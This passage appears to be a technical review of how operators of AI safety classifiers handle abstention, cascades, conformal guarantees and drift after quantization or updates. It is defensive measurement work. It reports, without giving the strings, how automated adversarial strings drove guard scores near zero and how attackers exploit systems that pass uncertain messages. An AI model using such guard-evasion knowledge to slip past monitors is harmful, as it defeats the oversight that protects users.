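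These formulas assume that the score is a true probability. If 3% of the messages scored 0.005 are unsafe, the system still passes every message with that score, even though a missed attack is harmful enough to justify reviewing them all. An operator who distrusts the probabilities can instead choose both thresholds by counting errors on labelled items, and then only the order of the scores matters.

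### The risk–coverage curve

Two numbers describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of items the classifier decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. For $N$ items with confidence $c_j$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_j \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\text{decision } j \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \tau]}$$

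*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a general model that answers multiple-choice questions. The first three columns below come from the paper's results, and the last two convert these into counts per 1,000 questions.

| Confidence at least | Coverage | Selective risk | Sent to review | Errors left among decided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.5% | 0 | 185 |
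| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% | 92 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 10.5% | 171 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 239 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% | 321 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% | 440 | 15 |

Reviewers find 60 errors in the first 92 reviews but only 19 in the last 119. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better.

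A single risk figure can mislead when most messages are safe. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a classifier that confidently labels everything "safe" has 100% coverage and a selective risk of only 1%, even though it misses every unsafe message. The operator has to count missed attacks and false alarms separately.

### Why the order of the scores matters

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its right decisions above all its wrong ones. If the ideal classifier's accuracy on all items is $a$, it makes no errors as long as its coverage, the share of items it decides, is at most $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, its accuracy on the items it decides is $a/c$. The model in the table is right 81.5% of the time, so with a perfect ranking it would make no errors instead of 34 at a coverage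 of 67.9%.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several causes, including ambiguous labels, a weak classifier, distribution shift and errors in the ranking. Recalibration can't reduce the shortfall if it preserves the order of the confidence scores. In their tests on small photographs, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging changes the order.

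A classifier that gives every decision the same confidence can be calibrated, but it is useless for abstention. A badly calibrated one that gives 0.99 to every right decision and 0.95 to every wrong one could abstain below 0.97 and withhold only the wrong decisions.

Some repairs change which items go to review. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes how decisions rank by confidence, but Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the logit difference. Suppose one message has a logit difference of 2 ("unsafe", 0.88) and another has −3 ("safe", 0.95). Adding 2 to both gives 4 and −1, so the "safe" verdict is now the less confident one. That would help with a guard that errs mainly by passing harmful messages. Histogram binning can make abstention worse. It replaces all the scores in a range with one value, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it because the choice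 among tied items becomes effectively random.

Raising the abstention threshold doesn't always make the remaining decisions more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy rises steadily with the threshold only if no band of scores is more accurate than the decisions above it. Suppose 400 decisions have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 and are 95% accurate, while 600 have a higher confidence but are 85% accurate. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers accuracy from 89% to 85%.

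Doku's experiments cover film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage, not safety classifiers. In one of them, confidence was based on the number of past ratings. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, raising the confidence threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Basing confidence on disagreement between several models worked better but did not solve the problem.

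### When the mistakes are confident

Abstention can miss most of a classifier's errors, as the simulated update by Sahoo and colleagues shows. Their frozen probe made about 483 errors per 1,000 decisions, and 72% of those errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. If the operator sent every decision with lower confidence to reviewers who never made a mistake, the reviewers would correct about 135 errors, and about 348 would remain.

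The decisions left to the system are also no more accurate than before. If about 72% of the right decisions also scored at least 0.8, as expected at chance-level accuracy, the system would decide 720 items and get 348 of them wrong, an error rate of 48%. Reviewing 280 items picked at random would have found as many errors. To leave fewer than 50 errors, people would have to review about 900 of the 1,000 items.

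Given the doubts about the simulation's figures, 348 is only an illustration, but the calculation applies to any classifier. The important quantity is the share of errors with confidence above the threshold, which Sahoo and colleagues call the silent failure rate. For the model in the table above, it is 18% at a threshold of 0.8 (34 of 185 errors), so reviewing the predictions below that threshold removes most of the mistakes.

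Abstention should work better after quantization, because Khan and Tiwari found with Laya that quantization mostly changes doubtful decisions. Abstention would do almost nothing for a reasoning guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1, because hardly any items would count as doubtful. Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention got worse as they distorted the inputs more strongly.

### Systems that ask a second model

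Kramár and colleagues combined their Gemini probes with a language model prompted to classify the same input. The system uses two thresholds on the probe's score $s(x)$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Sending roughly 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That cascade presumably sent less than 8% of inputs to Flash, since 8% of inputs of average length would cost about a twelfth of what Flash alone costs.

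The combination works because the two classifiers make different mistakes.

| Type of error | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

This also explains why asking the language model more often eventually made the results worse, since past the best point it was overruling the probe on items that the probe handled better. However, the margins of error are wide, and Kramár and colleagues found the best points from the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

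Like other forms of abstention, the cascade can't correct the probe's confident errors, because those inputs never reach the language model. The plain linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long inputs, and in a cascade many of those could pass without a second check. An update to the monitored model can also move inputs across either threshold. If every logit rises by 1, some attacks that used to pass unchecked now reach the language model, but some harmless inputs that the language model used to clear are now flagged without reaching it.

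In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose between two guards, Llama Guard 3-1B and the larger Llama Guard 3-8B. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would use the large guard only where the small one was wrong and the large one right. It would reach an F1 of 0.81 while using the large guard for 5.1% of items.

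The router reads the small guard's activations at the last token. Lee and colleagues trained it on examples labelled 1 if only the large guard was right and 0 otherwise, adding paraphrases because examples labelled 1 were rare. Across six test sets, the router identified the cases that only the large guard got right with an average F1 of 0.50. A simpler rule, which uses the large guard whenever the small guard's confidence is below about 0.89, averaged 0.35. The router is still far from perfect, and on the OpenAI Moderation set it scored lower than the simpler rule, 0.35 to 0.42.

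Temperature scaling lowered the simple rule's score from 0.35 to 0.17. The fixed abstention threshold must be responsible, since the order of the items stayed the same. Lee and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.89 after rescaling the scores, which probably sent far too many items to the large guard. An operator who recalibrates a classifier also needs to reset the threshold.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft go further in *CorrectGuard* and ignore the guard's own score. They built separate models that read a text and a guard's verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict is right. They used 13 safety and security datasets, each time training on twelve and testing on the one left out. The three guards they studied were right only 58% to 69% of the time on average, because many of the datasets consist of attacks.

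Keeping only the verdicts that seemed most reliable reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. With selective risk, the error rate among accepted decisions, limited to 10%, the best of these models for Qwen3Guard kept about 36% of its decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 360 would be accepted, 36 of them wrong, and 640 would be sent for review. With a 20% limit, 600 would be accepted, 120 of them wrong. Ordinary traffic should need fewer reviews than these test sets.

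An operator may not match these figures. Faulkner and colleagues sorted the test items by score and used the items' labels to see how many fitted within the limit, but an operator has no labels for live traffic. They also pooled all 13 datasets, so a model could do well partly by detecting which kinds of data the guard handles badly. The model that kept the most Qwen3Guard decisions had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.65 within single datasets, while another model reached 0.73.

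The estimated probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 20%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using them to rank decisions, not to estimate how often the guard is right.

### The classifier's own score or a second opinion

The classifier's own score requires no extra computation, but it comes from the same weights as the verdict, so a modification that damages one often damages the other. A second model that the operator has not modified avoids this problem. The trained router falls between these options because it uses the small guard's activations and may need retraining whenever that guard changes.

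Leong used an automated search to find strings of odd characters and appended them to harmful prompts. In the examples checked by hand, the strings lowered a small classifier's unsafe probability from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01, so abstention based on that classifier's own score would have let those prompts through. Llama Guard 3, which the search had not targeted, flagged 37 of 49 such prompts. But when a search targeted two related classifiers at once, the resulting strings brought both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

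The value of a second opinion also depends on the accuracy of the second model. With two labels, predicting that a guard is wrong is the same as predicting the opposite label. Faulkner and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, given ten examples, was right 84% of the time about whether Granite Guardian's verdict was correct. Reversing the verdicts it judged wrong would therefore give 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for the guard alone. The benefit comes from having a better classifier, and it was smaller for stronger guards. None of the prompted models exceeded Granite Guardian's own accuracy on every dataset.

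A model trained to spot one guard's mistakes may also go out of date when the guard changes. Faulkner and colleagues trained a separate set of these models for each guard because the guards make mistakes on different items. After fine-tuning a guard, an operator could run the old labelled datasets through it and retrain the mistake-spotting model on the new verdicts, which requires computation but no new human labels.

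When a system has just changed its classifier, a second model's judgment is a safer basis for abstention than the classifier's own score. That score is adequate if a test on labelled data shows that most of the changed classifier's errors still fall below the threshold.

### Who does the review

Abstention moves work elsewhere, and the operator has to pay for it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing such systems, adds up the expected cost of each request:

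$$\text{cost} = c_1 + q_r c_r + q_h c_h + \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the first check. A retry has probability $q_r$ and cost $c_r$, a human review has probability $q_h$ and cost $c_h$, and each kind of failure $k$ has probability $p_k$ and cost $L_k$. A more expensive first check can reduce the total cost if it avoids enough reviews and failures.

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and its classifier refers 8% of them for further review. Checking those 80,000 messages with a language model at a tenth of a cent each costs $80. At 30 seconds per message, human review would take 667 hours, or more than 80 people working eight hours each. If the language model leaves 1% of them undecided, one person can review those 800 in a day.

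Human reviewers also make mistakes, so *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under test. In the table from Allahyar and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 sends 119 more decisions to review, about 16% of which are wrong. The extra review helps only if reviewers are wrong less often than that. This isn't certain for safety decisions, because Ferrao and colleagues found that new labels for difficult prompts matched the original ones only 72% of the time.

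When nobody can review an item in time, the system must either block it or let it through by default. Suppose the classifier abstains on 50,000 of a day's million messages, including 400 of that day's 1,000 attacks. Blocking all 50,000 would stop 49,600 harmless messages, about 5% of all harmless traffic. Allowing them all would let through 40% of the attacks. If attackers know that the system allows uncertain messages, they only have to make the classifier unsure, which is presumably easier than making it confidently wrong.

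The system doesn't have to treat all doubtful messages alike. Without a reviewer, the cheapest rule is to block a message if

$$q \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

as Allahyar and colleagues write out. With the costs used earlier, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed attack, this threshold is about 0.05. The system would pass doubtful messages that score between 0.01 and 0.05 and block those between 0.05 and 0.8. However, this rule again needs true probabilities. If a modification has made the scores unreliable, a less drastic default may be better. *RADE* lists several, such as asking the user for missing information or blocking only actions that can't be undone.

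Some models learn to output "I don't know" instead of relying on a threshold for abstention. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this learned answer from deferral, which the operator's software imposes afterwards. Deferral is easier to control in a classifier that will change often, because fine-tuning can alter how often the model outputs "I don't know", while an operator can adjust a deferral threshold without changing the weights.

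### What a conformal guarantee covers

Risk–coverage curves describe past data and do not guarantee performance on new messages. *C-SafeGen* (2026) criticises existing safety classifiers for lacking formal guarantees. Split conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee, but it requires $n$ labelled messages that were not used to train the classifier.

For each message, the operator calculates how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the true label. This nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability given to that label. If an unsafe message has an unsafe probability of 0.8, its nonconformity is 0.2. The operator sorts the $n$ values and, for an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, takes the one at position

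$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 messages and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If the threshold is 0.35, the system keeps every label for a new message whose nonconformity is at most 0.35, meaning a probability of at least 0.65. When the unsafe probability is 0.8, the system keeps only "unsafe" and acts on it. When the unsafe probability is 0.55, neither label qualifies, so the system abstains. If the threshold were 0.7, both labels would qualify at 0.55, and the system would also abstain.

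The guarantee follows from ranking the messages by nonconformity. If the new message comes from the same source as the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the system keeps the true label. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls the required condition exchangeability. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, although a poor one will abstain more.

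The promise is only that the labels kept will include the true one for at least 90% of all messages. More than 10% of the system's own decisions can still be wrong. Suppose the system keeps both labels for 600 of 1,000 messages and decides the other 400. The true label is always one of the two, so all 100 permitted errors can fall on the 400 decisions, and a quarter of them could be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of guarantee and controls the error rate among accepted answers instead.

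The guarantee also does not apply to attacks specifically. If 1% of messages are unsafe, the system could miss all of them and still stay within a 10% error rate. An operator can limit missed attacks by running the procedure on unsafe messages alone, but this requires labelled attacks that resemble those the system will receive.

Small samples also limit the method. The 90% is an average over many possible samples, and with 99 messages the true figure for one threshold could easily be 85% or 95%. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled messages, because with fewer there is no value at position $k$.

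### What a modification does to the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires the same classifier to score both the labelled messages and the new one. If the operator quantizes or fine-tunes the classifier after setting the threshold, the threshold is based on the original model's scores but the new message's score comes from the modified model, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a change lowers the logit difference in favour of the true label by 0.5 for every message, and the system still keeps a label only if its probability is at least 0.65. A true label that had a probability of 0.70 now has 0.59, so the system drops it. The system likewise drops every true label that had a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. If these account for 6% of messages, the system now keeps the true label for 84% of messages instead of 90%, and nothing in its output shows the difference.

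The guarantee holds again if the operator uses the changed model to score new labelled messages from the same traffic and calculates a new threshold. Rescoring the old 99 messages would also work if the model was changed only by simple rounding and the traffic is the same. It wouldn't work if the operator had used those messages for fine-tuning or to choose between several modified versions, because the changed model would probably do better on them than on new ones.

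### Adjusting the guarantee without new labels

When the traffic changes, fresh labels are often unavailable. Weighted conformal prediction is meant to work without them by giving more weight to old labelled messages that resemble the new traffic. It still relies on the old nonconformity scores, so it does not correct for changes to the classifier itself. Leong tested a version of it on four unmodified safety classifiers.

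Each labelled message $x_i$ receives a weight $w_i$, an estimate of how much more common such messages are in the new traffic than in the old. The threshold then becomes the smallest value $q$ at which the messages with a nonconformity $\alpha_i$ of at most $q$ hold enough of the total weight:

$$\hat q_w = \inf\Bigl\{ q : \sum_{i:\,\alpha_i \le q} \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + 1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \Bigr\}$$

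Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression on the classifier's activations to tell old messages from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows how often the system kept the true label, with a target of 90%. The last three columns list the ordinary method's figure first and the weighted method's second.

| Classifier | Before the change | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with adversarial strings |
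|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 91% | 83% → 99% | 40% → 79% | 59% → 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% → 81% | 37% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% → 56% | 18% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 69% → 77% | 19% → 20% | 47% → 53% |

The weighting helped DeBERTa on two of the three changes and failed for the other three classifiers. Their activations have 768 to 4,096 numbers per message, and there were only 300 labelled messages, so the logistic regression could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore scored every old message as completely unlike the new traffic and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1. Because equal weights have no effect, the method produced roughly the ordinary threshold, without any error or warning.

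A common check on such weights would also have been misleading. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, measures how many messages the weighted sample is worth, and a high value is normally good. Here the method's failure made all 300 weights equal, which gives the highest possible value, 300. The small gains in the table come at least partly from the extra 1 in the threshold formula, which raises the threshold slightly when all the other weights are tiny.

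Leong found that compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights partly solved the problem. On the public jailbreaks, the system kept the true label for 88.5% of messages with Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% with ShieldGemma. The method failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers, and for both classifiers with 128. Leong did not measure the effect of compression on the other two kinds of change.

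The experiment's design limits what these percentages mean, as Leong acknowledges. All the labelled messages were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the test combined a change in wording with a complete change of label. A threshold set only on harmless messages carries no guarantee for harmful ones, even if the wording stays the same. The drop to 18% for Llama Guard 3 therefore does not measure the effect of paraphrasing. Some of the supposed paraphrases were also refusals by the model asked to write them.

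Leong's version also departs from the published method. It gives every new message a weight of 1 instead of its own estimated weight, and it doesn't correct for the unequal numbers of old and new messages. The mathematical guarantee for weighted conformal prediction therefore doesn't apply, even where the weights are sensible. Leong also didn't record how often the system abstained, so DeBERTa's 99% on the public jailbreaks could mean that the method worked very well, or that the system abstained on most messages by keeping both labels.

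## How can an operator find out that the scores have changed?

An operator who quantizes or retrains a classifier can run the old and new versions on the same messages and compare the scores before the new version goes live. This makes a planned change much easier to check than an unannounced one, such as a vendor's update or a new kind of traffic.

### Testing a planned change

The operator runs the old and new versions on the same messages, applies the real threshold to both, and lists every message whose decision changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, base their test on these changed decisions alone. Let $b$ be the number of decisions that were right and are now wrong, and $c$ the number that were wrong and are now right. If the new version is as accurate as the old one, a changed decision is equally likely to fall in either group, like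 a coin toss. The probability of seeing at least $b$ new mistakes by chance is then

$$P = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose the two versions disagree on 40 of 2,000 messages, and the new version is wrong on 28 of them and right on 12. Then $P$ is 0.8%, which is strong evidence that the new version is worse, even though accuracy has only dropped from, say, 90.0% to 89.2%. An operator who treated the two results as separate samples would calculate a standard error of 0.97 points, rather than the paired standard error of 0.32 points, and dismiss the drop as noise.

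With the paired test, the operator also has to label only the 40 messages whose decisions changed, instead of all 2,000. In a classifier with two labels, exactly one version is right about each of those 40, and the unchanged decisions don't affect the difference in accuracy between the versions.

Some decisions change even when nobody has modified the model, because computers round intermediate results differently from run to run. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B with the same command, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. Those tests included long written answers, in which a small difference can grow, so the one-word verdicts of a guard should change less often. The operator can measure this noise by running the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language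 Models* (2026) compares a model with itself in this way and sets in advance how large a difference counts as negligible.

A test with too few messages will usually find no significant drop in accuracy, even if there is one. If 2% of decisions change, the operator needs about 5,000 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. Only the 100 or so messages whose decisions changed would need labels.

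Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating changed answers as damage in themselves. One 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.7% of its results with no loss of accuracy, while another 8-bit setting changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Counting the changes could not have shown which one had lost accuracy. But newly missed attacks and corrected false alarms can cancel out in overall accuracy, so the operator should run the test separately on unsafe and safe messages.

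The test should also use the software that will run the classifier in production. In the same study, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they loaded the copy in a different program.

### How many messages to label

A paired test shows whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not how good either of them is. For that, the operator needs a labelled random sample. To estimate an accuracy of $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the sample size is

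$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 points, $n$ is about 384. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many messages, about 1,537.

If 1% of traffic is unsafe, 384 random messages contain about four unsafe ones, so the sample is nearly useless for measuring recall. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 3 points takes 384 unsafe messages, or about 38,000 random ones. In practice, the operator would combine a random sample with a separate set of known attacks.

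Checking for a low false alarm rate needs a different calculation. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ safe messages is $(1-r)^n$. At a rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 messages, so an operator who tests 3,000 safe messages and gets no false alarms can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Leong uses a slightly stricter standard, by which no false alarms in 1,000 messages shows only that the rate is below 0.37%. By that standard, an operator would need about 3,700 messages without a false alarm to conclude that the rate is below 0.1%.

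A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 messages. With about 4,700 messages, a classifier can pass with one false alarm, and with about 6,300 it can pass with two. Labelling still takes little work, because only flagged messages can be false alarms. The operator can run the classifier on thousands of messages from ordinary traffic and label only the few it flags.

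These sample sizes assume that the messages are independent. Twenty rewordings of each of 20 attacks make 400 test items, but they may provide little more information than 20 independent items. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for related items can be more than three times the usual ones. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error takes nine times as many items.

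Labelling only flagged messages also hides missed attacks. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that human labellers agreed with 83.7% of the flags the social network's moderation service placed on posts. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful ones.

Operators can use a language model to label larger samples, but its mistakes distort the results most when unsafe messages are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 messages are unsafe, and the labelling model catches 90% of them but wrongly labels 2% of the safe ones. It marks 900 unsafe and 1,980 safe messages as unsafe, so the measured share is 2.9%, nearly three times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that tests its labelling model against expert labels before use and again at intervals.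 An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true 1% by subtracting 2% from the measured share and dividing the result by 0.88 (90% minus 2%). In simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), an adjustment for the labelling model's errors remained unbiased when the new data had a different mix of true labels, while most of the alternatives became biased.

### Noticing an unannounced change

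The simplest way to detect an unannounced update is to score the same set of messages every day. Since the text never changes, any difference beyond the usual rounding noise must come from the classifier, its software or, for a probe, the monitored model. If live scores shift while the scores on this set stay the same, the traffic has probably changed.

An operator can track average confidence on live traffic without labels, but it can miss the worst failures. Suppose a classifier used to label attacks "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.98, and after an update it labels them "safe" with the same confidence. It now misses every attack, but its average confidence hasn't changed. Sahoo and colleagues' frozen probe also stayed fairly confident as its accuracy collapsed. The share of blocked messages has a similar weakness, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, because a new kind of attack that gets through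 doesn't reduce the number of blocks.

A better alarm compares the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D_w = \sup_x \bigl|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

Here $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ is the same share for the latest $w$ scores. If 96% of the reference scores but only 70% of the latest 100 are at or below 0.1, the gap at 0.1 is 0.26. The statistic is the largest such gap across all values of $x$. Each new message's score replaces the oldest one in the window.

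Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 gaps. The usual significance tables don't apply because they assume a single comparison, and a sliding window makes hundreds of overlapping ones.

Detection also depends on the number of reference scores. In one test, paraphrased harmful prompts gradually replaced 30% of the traffic. With 100 reference scores, the alarm threshold was 0.292, and the monitor detected the change in four of ten streams. With 500, the threshold was 0.187, and the monitor detected it in all ten.

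### How well the alarm worked

The main experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window lengths. Each run used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%).

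The alarm went off at some point in all 800 runs, so the other 106 were not missed shifts. In those 106, it went off before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both.

The average delay was 39.7 messages with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives average delays for four of the shifts, with results from both window sizes combined. Singlish is the colloquial English of Singapore.

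| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

Adversarial strings were the slowest shift to detect for DeBERTa but the fastest for Llama Guard 3, so an operator can't assume that a detection delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

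Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. Each stream had 500 prompts. A service with a million messages a day receives the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. A window of 100 messages would also cover less than nine seconds of its traffic. A large service would need much longer windows and a stricter threshold.

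Leong set a threshold for DeBERTa on harmless prompts from one source, then tested it on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new threshold on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

The main limitation is that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful while the reference prompts were all harmless. Even a perfect classifier gives harmful prompts higher scores, which is enough to set off the alarm. The 86.8% therefore measures how often the monitor detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

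The fifth shift consisted of harmful passages inside long harmless texts. Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text. The alarm still went off after an average of 25 to 47 messages, depending on the classifier.

The monitor is also poor at detecting rare attacks. If a share $m$ of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same, the gap between the two underlying distributions can't exceed $m$. Attacks that make up 1% of traffic can open a gap of at most 0.01, far below the thresholds of 0.187 and 0.292. Even in a single comparison, the window and the reference would each need about 37,000 scores to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

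In Leong's simulation, the KS monitor detected 80% of the changes only when about 20% of messages were shifted. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with only 4% shifted, after about 930 messages. But its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, since it was near 6% in one run and 100% in another.

The best response to an alarm is to label a fresh sample. Adjusting the system automatically is riskier, because the conformal reweighting that Leong tried mostly failed.

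### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled traffic. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence. The operator uses a labelled set to find the confidence threshold $t$ for which the share of items scoring below $t$ equals the error rate on that set. The share of new traffic scoring below $t$ is then the estimated error rate for that traffic.

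Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 labelled messages wrong, and its 80 least confident decisions are those with confidence below 0.71. If 15% of its decisions on new traffic fall below 0.71, one method would estimate an error rate of 15%. The 80 least confident decisions don't have to be the 80 mistakes, but the method assumes that the share of decisions below 0.71 rises and falls with the error rate. Across several image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

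Even average confidence carries some information about accuracy. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) estimated accuracy from the change in average confidence, and their estimates were better than those based on common measures of distance between datasets. This supports using the method on image classifiers under many kinds of shift, but it doesn't help with attacks that a guard confidently labels "safe".

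No method can work for every change without labels, as Garg and colleagues prove. The operator sees only the messages and the scores, and the same messages can have different correct labels. Suppose an unfamiliar phrase starts to appear in 5% of messages, and the classifier passes them with a confidence of 0.98. The classifier is right if the phrase is harmless slang, but if it is a code word for a drug, those decisions, 5% of the total, are wrong. The operator sees the same text and scores either way. A change of policy causes the same problem.

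*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased under distribution shift. A second model can provide independent evidence, but its estimates also need checking, since the estimates from Faulkner and colleagues' models were poorly calibrated. The team designed these models for services whose privacy rules stop people from reading live messages. For services that also forbid software from reading the messages, the team replaced each text with a scrambled numerical representation. Using these representations, and with errors limited to 10% of accepted decisions, the system could accept only 14.4% of decisions from gpt-oss-safeguard and under 2% from the other two guards.

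In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to build an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls. They train a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of itself. They repeatedly compare these versions with the main classifier on familiar data, each time recording the largest share of decisions on which any one version disagrees. The alarm goes off when the largest share on new data is higher than nearly all of those records.

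The method is based on the idea that plausible versions of a classifier agree on inputs it handles well and disagree where its output is unreliable. The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and the team tested the method on medical records and images, not on safety classifiers. The method also requires a specially trained last layer, so an operator can't add it to a commercial guard model that returns only a score.

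### What each check can detect

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions on the same messages | Changed decisions at the real threshold, and whether more of them became wrong | Changes on kinds of message missing from the test | Changed decisions only |
| Random sample of live traffic | The current error rate, including the effect of a new policy | Rare missed attacks, unless the sample is very large | Hundreds to thousands |
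| Fixed messages scored every day | Silent changes to the classifier, its software or a probe's monitored model | Changes in traffic | None |
| KS test on live scores | Large changes in scores, whatever the cause | Changes that affect few messages, and whether accuracy fell | None |
| Accuracy estimate without labels | Losses of accuracy that also lower confidence | Confident mistakes and changes of policy | None, but needs an older labelled set |
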